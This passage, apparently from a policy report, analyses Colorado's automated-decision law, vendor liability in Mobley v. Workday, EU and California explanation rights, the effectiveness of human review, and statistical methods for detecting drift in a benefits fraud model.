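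The vendor lacks information too. It does not know that the retailer's recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, or how the people hired turned out, unless the retailer tells it. Colorado's documentation duties send information only from developer to deployer, so the two organisations have to arrange the rest in their contract. Useful terms would include:

- test results by group before purchase, and a trial on the deployer's own past cases;
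- access for the deployer's auditor, including the right to run invented applications through the tool;
- notice of updates, say 30 days ahead, with time to test the new version and the option of keeping the old one for a while;
- export of inputs, scores and version numbers in a standard format, including after the contract ends;
- storage of old versions for as long as people can challenge decisions made with them;
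- a deadline for answering questions about a disputed decision;
- a duty on the deployer to report its cut-offs, suspected errors and any use outside the instructions.

Vendors will most resist the option of keeping an old version, since a vendor with thousands of customers does not want to maintain dozens of versions. A vendor could instead offer to rerun disputed cases on an archived copy. A government department or large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small employer usually has to accept the standard contract. That is a good reason to put the basic disclosures in law, as Colorado has done.

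### Who pays when a decision is unlawful

If a system discriminates, the same division of knowledge makes it difficult to say who is responsible. In a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court will allocate fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose an applicant rejected by a retailer wins $50,000. The court might find the vendor 60 per cent at fault for training its tool on skewed hiring records, and the retailer 40 per cent at fault for ignoring an instruction to check low scores by hand. The vendor would owe $30,000 and the retailer $20,000. The act itself does not let the applicant collect the full award from either one, so unless other Colorado law does, she could lose most of it if the vendor went bankrupt.

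The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a developer sold a tool for ranking office staff and a retailer used it to choose warehouse workers, the retailer would probably bear the liability alone. But if the developer's sales brochure had promoted the tool for warehouses, a warning in the manual would not protect the developer from liability.

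Many software contracts contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to pay the other's legal losses. Colorado voids such a clause if it protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. A developer that supplied the required documentation can still get an indemnity for uses it never intended, and either party may buy insurance.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, would leave more to the contract. The party that actually makes the decision would be legally responsible, and the two companies could negotiate who bears the cost. This works well enough when both have lawyers and other companies they could deal with. However, a small shop might sign a standard form that makes it pay for faults in a model it cannot inspect, while the vendor loses a financial reason to fix them. Colorado's rule seems better for that shop, although insurance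 will somewhat weaken the incentive to fix faults.

The AI Act assigns duties but does not provide for compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. A deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a retailer that uses a general text-analysis program to score CVs becomes the "provider" of a hiring system and must prepare the full technical file. The original developer must normally cooperate and supply information, but it need not hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The retailer would then have to document a model it knows almost nothing about.

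### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on vendor liability concerns Workday, a company that sells human-resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

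Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, whether the company does it with software or with people reading CVs.

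Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that the employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, she wrote, it appeared that nobody would be.

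Judge Lin rejected two of Mobley's other arguments, ruling that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and that he had not alleged facts suggesting it meant to discriminate. His main claims are therefore about disparate impact, meaning that the tools disproportionately exclude a group whether or not anyone intends it. At this stage, Lin had to assume that his factual allegations were true.

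The difficulty with treating Workday as an agent is that, in ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the control of the person who appoints it, but employers cannot inspect Workday's model or direct its scoring. Lin noted that the complaint did not describe Workday as being under its customers' tight control, and gave this as a reason for holding the vendor liable separately. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can override decisions, change settings or cancel the contract. The right to cancel proves little, because customers can cancel an email service too. The power to override individual rejections is better evidence, because it concerns the function that the employer handed over.

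Chang adds that a vendor can be an agent even if its tool only makes recommendations, provided recruiters almost always follow them. The parties could test this with decision records. Recruiters who overrode 200 of 1,000 low scores were probably using their own judgment, while those who overrode only 3 were probably deferring to the tool. California has since adopted a similar idea in its employment rules, under which an agent can exercise an employer's traditional functions through an automated decision system.

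### The state of the case in late 2026

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, a group case that people must choose to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the collective to HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired the year before. Workday may leave an employer out only if it proves that its software gave that employer no scores or rankings, or that the employer never scored or screened anyone with the AI features.

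On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that the law could not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software can penalise signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated, and in September Chang expected a ruling on the evidence within the next few years.

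That evidence is divided between vendor and employers. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of that data, so the court found that Workday lacked the necessary control over it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs can instead request the data from each employer. By January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any employer, although they had received a customer list the previous October. Lin said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

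Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. The ruling gives vendors a reason to run such tests through their lawyers, and employers a reason to demand separate results in the contract. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a regulator there will be in a stronger position than Mobley's lawyers, because developers will have to put signed test reports in the technical file.

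## Telling people, explaining decisions and providing human review

People can ask for an automated decision system's records only if they know an organisation has used the system on them. Some laws therefore require the deployer to tell people about the system, explain a refusal, correct wrong data and have a person review the case. Colorado's SB 26-189 covers each of these steps.

Suppose a shop worker in Colorado claims a benefit for people who earn up to $1,500 a month. The benefits agency's software estimates her income for the coming months from employers' reports and recommends whether to pay. She earns $900, but her employer has just changed its name, so the software counts her wages twice and estimates $1,800. An officer follows the recommendation and refuses the claim.

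### What Colorado requires before and after a refusal

Before deciding, the agency must tell the shop worker that it uses such software in decisions like hers. A prominent link beside the claim form is enough if it shows her how to get more information.

The act's more useful duties begin with an "adverse outcome", which the Colorado General Assembly defined as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. Worse prices or terms than similar people get also count, but only if they are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted a stricter threshold. It warned that notices and reviews for minor decisions would take staff time away from people with serious complaints. That would be a real drawback, but the act already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions such as scheduling.

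Within 30 days of the decision, the agency must give the shop worker:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it;
- simple instructions for finding out the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to see and correct her data and to ask for human review.

This list does not include the reasons for the decision. The first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added them. Under that draft, a deployer would have to state its principal reasons specifically, such as an applicant's credit score and length of employment rather than "internal standards". If a reason was a score or an inference about the person, the deployer would have to disclose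 it and identify the data behind it. A deployer that could not accurately explain why its system contributed to a refusal would break the rule.

Much of this comes from federal credit law, which since the 1970s has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusals. Lenders that already send such notices can add the information Colorado requires.

The department published that draft in August 2026 and revised it on 6 October. The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Other business groups made similar complaints at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer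 Compliance Window*. The timetable is tight because a company cannot finish designing its letters until it knows what they must contain.

The October draft also presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a careful officer may reach the same conclusion independently. But a deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. It seems right to put this burden on the deployer, because it has the records that the shop worker lacks.

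The Chamber's request to exclude fixed "if-then" rules altogether is harder to justify. If they were excluded, an agency could argue that its software only compares income with a limit, and the shop worker would lose her rights even though the error was in the income figure.

Some refusals fall outside these duties. Health-care providers and health plans subject to federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, except when acting as employers. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate rules on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the act.

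### What "the logic involved" means in the EU

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

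A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

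NetChoice, which represents internet companies, argued in Colorado that disclosures "should explain decisions, not expose systems". The EU court takes a similar approach to formulas but gives companies less control over what they keep secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Colorado's act lets the deployer withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it has done so.

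The European right is also narrower in that it clearly applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, which excludes those an officer really made. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's privacy rules have a similar limit and apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Colorado's act also applies to small businesses and non-profit organisations that fall below California's thresholds.

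| Step | Colorado, from January 2027 | GDPR | California's privacy rules, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | That the deployer uses such a system | That the decision is automated, with general information about its logic and consequences | How the system works, what data affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out |
| Explanation after a refusal | Sent to everyone within 30 days | On request, normally within a month | On request, including the output and how the business used it |
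| Correction | Facts, but not scores, predictions or opinions | Inaccurate personal data | Under the state's general privacy law |
| Human involvement | Review, where "commercially reasonable" | Human intervention and a chance to contest most solely automated decisions | Either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |

Under one of California's exceptions, the retailer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for its CV-ranking tool if two conditions are met. The retailer must use the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool must work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant would find it very hard to check either condition.

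Colorado's automatic letter is probably the biggest practical advantage in the table. A right to ask for an explanation helps people who already suspect a mistake, but the shop worker may assume she earns too much and so not ask.

### Two letters about one refusal

The agency could send the shop worker this letter:

> We have refused your claim. Our officer used an automated system to help make this decision. The main reason was your income. On our website, you can learn about the system, see or correct your data, or ask for a human review.

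With working links and a fuller description of her rights, this would probably satisfy the act. It might also satisfy the August draft, because one of the draft's sample letters tells a student that income, bank statements and school grades were the reasons for a smaller scholarship, without giving any figures. But the rule on inferences might apply to the agency's letter if an estimate of income counts as an inference.

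A more useful letter would be only a little longer:

> We have refused your claim because we estimated your income at $1,800 a month. The limit is $1,500. Our software added two amounts that the tax office holds for February: $900 from Hill Street Stores and $900 from HSS Retail. If you have only one of these jobs, your income is $900 and we would approve your claim. If anything here is wrong, you can send us your February payslip by 2 April. An officer who has not worked on your claim will check it and can overturn the decision. You will have an answer by 16 April. You can ask for this check even if you have no payslip.

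Both letters are truthful and give income as the reason. After reading the vague one, the shop worker might think the limit was below $900 and give up. With the detailed letter, she can find the error in a minute, because it includes the figures, their source and the limit, and she knows she has only one job. She also learns from it what evidence would change the result and who will look at it. An agency could test its letters by giving them to volunteers with a case file containing a deliberate mistake, and counting how many find it.

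Colorado has not settled whether deployers must name their sources of personal data. The October draft requires them to name each one, and presumes that they know where their vendors and data brokers got the data. Crenshaw wants deployers to disclose only categories, such as "public records". That would not tell the shop worker to contact the tax office, so the duplicate entry would remain there. But the Chamber has a point that a small employer may be unable to identify a broker's own suppliers. A fairer rule might require the employer to name its direct source and pass on whatever it knows about earlier ones.

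Explanations of a trained model are harder to write. Suppose the retailer tells a rejected applicant that two more years of stock-control experience would have put her in the top 20. Even if this is true, a dozen other changes to her CV might have had the same effect, perhaps including the removal of a career break, and the retailer can choose to mention the least embarrassing one. The applicant would have a much better chance of contesting the result if the retailer had to report the factors that lowered her score most.

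### Correcting the data

Under Colorado's act, the shop worker can correct facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can have the duplicate wage entry removed, but she cannot demand that the agency replace its estimate of her future income with one she prefers. This distinction is sensible as long as the agency then recalculates the estimate. The August draft would require the agency to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result.

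Under that draft, a person's own statement that the data are wrong would also be enough, without proof, if the deployer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support them. The deployer would have 45 days to respond and, where possible, would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. The suspension may matter more than the correction to someone whose payments the agency has stopped.

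People need to see their data before they can correct it. The October draft gives them access to the software's inputs and its final score or recommendation. According to Crenshaw, people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates. A single score would reveal very little, but someone who submitted hundreds of invented applications could learn more. A company could limit this by checking applicants' identities, without hiding scores from everybody.

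If a third party holds the data, the deployer must, within 15 days, send the person a list of everyone who has it, with instructions for exercising her rights with each. The Chamber wants to extend the deadline to 45 days and require the deployer to identify only the company that supplied the data.

### The five conditions for a human reviewer

A person who has had an adverse outcome can also ask for "meaningful human review". The act sets five conditions for the reviewer, and the August draft added detail to each.

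| Condition in the act | What the August draft added |
|---|---|
| Has authority to approve, change or override the decision | Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, who needs protection from retaliation |
| Considers the relevant primary evidence available | The reviewer must know the subject well enough for what is at stake |
| Has training for the review | Training must cover accuracy, objectivity, the subject, and the information the system uses |
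| Does not default to the system's output | No automated decision system may assist in the review, and the reasons must be specific to the evidence |
| Has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors | The deployer must keep a record of the reviewer's access to this information |

In the shop worker's case, the primary evidence is her payslip. A reviewer who only checked that the software had added $900 and $900 correctly would not meet the conditions. Under the draft, the reviewer should also, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The agency would have to acknowledge her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

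Crenshaw argues that the October version of these rules is too prescriptive because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That description leaves out three of the five conditions, including the one about evidence. The consumer groups make the opposite complaint. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, said in October that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

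An example in the August draft supports EPIC's concern. A shop's software rejects a customer's application for a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and the review ends there. If the score was wrong, the customer would have to discover and correct the error separately. The review would confirm only that the software had followed its instructions, and Robodebt's software mostly did that too.

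The duty also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, that would depend on factors including the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. The deployer would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, and would normally have to provide one after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. NetChoice wants the number of decisions to count as well. That would give the companies that automate the most refusals the strongest excuse for not reviewing them, although these companies can also spread the cost of hiring reviewers over more customers.

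### How often people overrule a wrong output

These conditions achieve little if reviewers tend to agree with the software. Most experimental evidence is about people who see a system's output while making the original decision, like the officer who first refused the shop worker.

In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgement. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 45 per cent.

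*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, found something similar in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates of different races. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90 per cent of the time. Recruiters might reject its recommendations more often, because the participants were not choosing future colleagues and had nothing to lose by agreeing.

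But professionals also did poorly in a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025. In it, 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

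Evidence on how human review works in practice is mixed. In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They had little time for each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. The figure doesn't measure how many categories were wrong, but it is very unlikely that the software was right 99 per cent of the time.

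Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and found that screeners had departed from the recommendation more often when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but the caller's account and other records gave them reasons to doubt a score that did not fit.

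### Whether review makes bad systems look acceptable

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He proposed that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting the system.

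Robodebt is an example of the problem, since the tribunal's reviews of individual debts left the averaging in place. Green's proposal would have required officials to defend the averaging itself. But a public review can also fail, and when an approved system decides a case wrongly, someone still has to help the person affected.

The reply to Green is that reviewers fail mostly because organisations give them no real chance to succeed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. Reviewers also need time, because even a well-trained one cannot read a medical record in a second or two. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its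 software had flagged for refusal. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple tool for speeding up payments.

The Allegheny study supports this reply, but the radiology experiment gives reason not to rely on it too heavily, because those radiologists had authority and the evidence in front of them. The order of work may also matter. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants liked these measures less than ordinary explanations, which may be one reason employers rarely use them.

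A review after a refusal also has an advantage over the settings in most experiments, because the reviewer knows what is disputed. The shop worker's reviewer can check one fact against a payslip that the software never had, without having to guess whether to trust a score. Appeals against US health insurers suggest that such reviews can change many decisions. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Not all of the refusals involved software, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the figure shows that reviewers did more than confirm earlier decisions.

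Colorado's condition that a reviewer must not default to the system's output needs a test, because the share of decisions she overturns means little by itself. If she overturns 5 per cent of refusals, she may be careless or the software may be good. The agency could check by mixing 40 old refusals that it knows were wrong into her ordinary work. If she overturns 36 of them, the review is working well, but if she overturns only 8, the agency should find out whether she lacks time, evidence or the confidence to disagree. The test would take a few days of staff time a year and would provide part of the evidence that Green demands.

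Human review, however good, helps only the people who ask for it. The KFF figures imply that appeals reversed about 10 per cent of all refusals, and nobody knows how many unchallenged refusals were also wrong. If the shop worker wins, the agency will learn that its software counts wages twice when an employer changes its name. Her former colleagues may have received the same refusal, but the act does not require the agency to look for them.

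## Monitoring a system in use and detecting that it has got worse

Unless the shop worker's former colleagues appeal too, the agency will find the errors in their cases only if it looks for them. The routine way to look is monitoring, which means continuing to measure the system after release on the claims it really processes. Monitoring can reveal a fault that was there from the start, such as the doubled wages. It can also show that a system that did well in testing has become less accurate or less fair, which can happen even if nobody changes the software. Deliberate updates are a separate problem, because then someone knows that the system has changed.

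### Writing the plan

The agency's other model picks claims for investigation. It flags 500 of 5,000 claims a month, and 40 per cent of those flags turn out to be correct. A monitoring plan for it might look like this.

| Step | The agency's decision |
|---|---|
| Choose measures | Precision, overall and by group; the share of unflagged claims that are wrong; the spread of scores |
| Set a baseline | 40 per cent precision, measured on 2,000 flagged claims in a trial |
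| Sample cases | All flagged claims, plus 100 unflagged claims a month picked at random |
| Obtain ground truth | The investigator's finding, corrected after any appeal |
| Set alarm limits | Review the model if 59 or fewer flags in a batch of 180 were right |
| Name who can stop the system | The head of claims or her deputy, on the same day and without the vendor's agreement |

The baseline has to come from the claims the agency ordinarily handles. If it came from a vendor's test that made the system look better than it is, it would set off an alarm in the first week, even though nothing had changed.

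An agency learns whether a model's flags were right only as investigators close the cases, and the easy cases tend to close first. Suppose the model flags 500 claims in March, and investigators close 300 of them by the end of April. Many of these claimants settle the matter by sending in a payslip, so only 90 of the 300 flags, or 30 per cent, are right. The other 200 cases take until July, and 110 of those flags turn out to be right. Precision for March is therefore 200 out of 500, the usual 40 per cent, but anyone who calculated it in April would have seen a sharp fall. The agency can avoid this mistake by grouping claims by the month in which the model scored them, and calculating precision only once investigators have closed nearly all of a month's cases.

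A warning that a system has got worse achieves little if the person who sees it can't act without persuading a colleague whose savings target depends on the system. Robodebt's managers had damning figures by January 2017 and kept the scheme running for nearly three more years. The monitoring plan also needs a fallback, such as letting investigators choose claims themselves for a few weeks, because an agency with no other way to do the work will be slow to switch the model off.

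### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the incoming cases, or in how they relate to the outcome, that makes a system less accurate or less fair.

The mix of claims an agency receives can change even if each type of claim is as likely to be wrong as before. For example, a supermarket chain might close, leading hundreds of its former staff to claim benefits in the same month. Their records would contain redundancy payments and final pay for unused holiday. The training data contained few such records, so the model may score them inaccurately.

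The meaning of the cases changes if, for example, parliament lets claimants earn $300 more a month before they lose any benefit. The agency still receives the same sorts of claims, with the same gaps between declared and reported earnings, and the model gives them the same scores. But an undeclared $200, which used to mean an overpayment, now often makes no difference to what the agency owes. The model still flags 500 claims a month, but perhaps 150 of those flags are right, down from 200.

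The agency can spot a change in the mix of claims almost immediately, because it needs only the claims themselves. To detect a change in what the claims mean, it must either wait for investigators to report back or have someone who knows how the model works read new legislation, which is much faster. A good plan would list outside events that prompt a check of the model, such as changes in benefit rules or in the tax office's reporting.

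### The population stability index

Lenders often use the population stability index to watch for changes in the incoming cases. They divide the scores into bands and compare each band's share of cases in a baseline period, *e*, with its share now, *a*. The index is the sum over all the bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm. When a band's share changes, the two factors have the same sign, so increases and decreases both add to the index and cannot cancel out.

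| Score band | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Index | | | | | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable, so these figures would not trigger a warning. Yet at the benefits agency, claims in the high band would have risen from 1,000 to 1,500 a month.

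Precision could easily have fallen at the same time. Suppose the agency investigates every claim above a fixed score, and the number of flags also grows by half, from 500 to 750. If the original 500 still contain 200 wrong claims but the extra 250 contain only 25, precision falls from 40 per cent to 30 per cent (225 out of 750). The index does not measure outcomes, so it would be 0.063 whether the extra flags were all right or all wrong. When parliament changes the earnings rule, the scores do not change, so the index is zero even though precision falls by the same ten points.

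The index can also miss a large change in a small group. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 claimants are seasonal farm workers, whose scores used to be spread across the bands like everyone else's. A change in how farms report wages then pushes all 250 into the high band, so the model now scores every one of them as suspicious. The overall shares move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.475, 0.285 and 0.24, which gives an index of 0.009, less than a tenth of the warning level.

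Calculating a separate index for the farm workers would reveal this, but the 0.1 warning level is unreliable for very small groups because it is the same regardless of the number of cases. With 5,000 claims in each period, chance alone produces an average index of less than 0.001, so a value of 0.063 is certainly a real change. With 40 claims in each period and three bands, chance alone produces an average of about 0.1, and the agency would get a warning more than a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

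The index is still worth calculating because it takes almost no effort and needs no investigations. A high value is a good reason to check outcomes sooner, but they still need checking when the value is low.

### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

If a system flags 500 claims a month and its precision falls from 40 to 30 per cent, investigators examine 350 correct claims a month instead of 300. The agency would like to detect such a fall quickly, but chance variation can look the same as a real decline. It therefore has to choose what rates of false alarms and missed declines it will accept.

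A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of an alarm when precision is really unchanged, and an 80 per cent chance of an alarm when it has really fallen to 30 per cent. Statisticians call the 80 per cent figure the test's power. The test is usually two-sided, which means that an unexpected rise also sets it off. That is sensible here, because a rise may mean that investigators have started accepting weaker evidence. The number of closed cases the agency needs is then

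n = (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 181.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent figures respectively. The square roots measure how much individual results vary at each level of precision. In a batch of 180 flags, the agency would expect 72 to be right at the old precision and 54 at the new one, and the alarm limit of 59 lies between the two.

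Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases, because the formula squares the size of the fall.

| Fall in precision | Closed cases needed | All claimants (500 flags a month) | A group with 40 flags a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 42 | 3 days | 1 month |
| 40% to 30% | 181 | 11 days | 4½ months |
| 40% to 35% | 742 | 6 weeks | 18½ months |

These times cover only the flags, so the agency must add the time investigations take. If an investigation lasts two months, the agency would detect a ten-point fall in precision in the group with 40 flags about six and a half months after it began. By then, investigators would have examined about 26 people in the group whom they would not have examined at the old precision.

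Testing the group every month doesn't solve the problem. With only 40 cases, the limit has to be so low that the agency would have about a 20 per cent chance of noticing the fall in any one month. A monthly report of "no significant change" would therefore be accurate but almost worthless as evidence that the system had not got worse for that group.

The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the baseline of 40 per cent as exactly known. That is nearly true for the whole agency after a trial with 2,000 flags, but a small group would have contributed far fewer. If the agency has to estimate the group's old precision from a sample as small as the new one, it needs about 356 cases from each period, or nearly nine months of flags before the change and the same again after it.

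Monitoring many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the agency tests ten groups and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. Stricter limits would reduce that chance, but the agency would then need even more cases from each group to detect a real decline.

For small groups, the agency would often do better to read the files. An experienced official can read 40 closed cases in a few days. If five of them involve an employer that changed its name, she has found a fault and its cause months before any test could establish that precision had fallen. Reading the files will not show how common the fault is, but the agency can estimate that from its records once it knows what to search for.

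### Errors that nobody investigates

Precision would stay at 40 per cent even if the number of wrong claims that the model misses rose from 90 a month to 450. The agency could detect such a rise by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims each month. A sample of 100 would contain about 2 wrong claims if the model misses 90, and about 10 if it misses 450. One month's result could be due to chance, but after six months the agency would have investigated 600 unflagged claims and found about 12 wrong ones in the first case or about 60 in the second. With 12, it could be fairly confident that between 1 and 3.5 per cent of unflagged claims are wrong, and with 60, between 8 and 13 per cent.

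If the agency has only enough investigators for 500 cases a month, it must drop 100 flagged claims to make room for the random sample. It should drop those with the lowest scores, where the model is probably least often right. The more serious objection is that at least 90 of the 100 people in the sample have done nothing wrong, and the agency has no reason to suspect any of them. This objection is fair if the checks involve home visits and demands for bank statements, but much weaker if the agency first compares the claim with payroll records, keeps paying, and contacts the claimant only when something does not match. Random checks also select people from all groups at the same rate, which most models cannot be relied on to do.

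The investigators should not know which claims the model flagged. If they expect to find an error, they may look harder for one or count a doubtful case as wrong, which makes the model's precision look better than it is. Mixing the random claims with the flagged ones hides which are which. The random claims also give the agency better data if it ever retrains the model, because training data drawn only from flagged claims would leave out the errors the earlier model missed.

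The retailer cannot check its rejected applicants in this way, because few employers will hire people at random to see how they perform. It could instead give a recruiter 20 of the 480 applications that the tool ranked too low for anyone to see, withhold the scores, and count how many of the applicants she would have interviewed. This compares the tool with her judgement, which is also fallible, but it would at least show whether the tool had begun to rank good candidates too low.

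A lender can learn more about how rejected applicants would have repaid by approving a small random share of those just below its cut-off and tracking their repayments. Some will default, which costs the lender money and can harm the borrowers. The lender can limit both by keeping these loans small.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers the problems of baselines, drift and ground truth. The study, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

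The team started with 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories, partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and 157 members of a NIST consortium. The study reports more than 250 participants in total, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team extended the reading list to 87 papers. The final list has six categories, which the examples in the table apply to the benefits agency.

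| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Precision in each month's flags |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | Claims left unscored because the link to the tax office failed |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Investigators who uphold flags within seconds |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Fraudsters who have worked out how to keep a score low |
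| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Refusal letters sent after the legal deadline |
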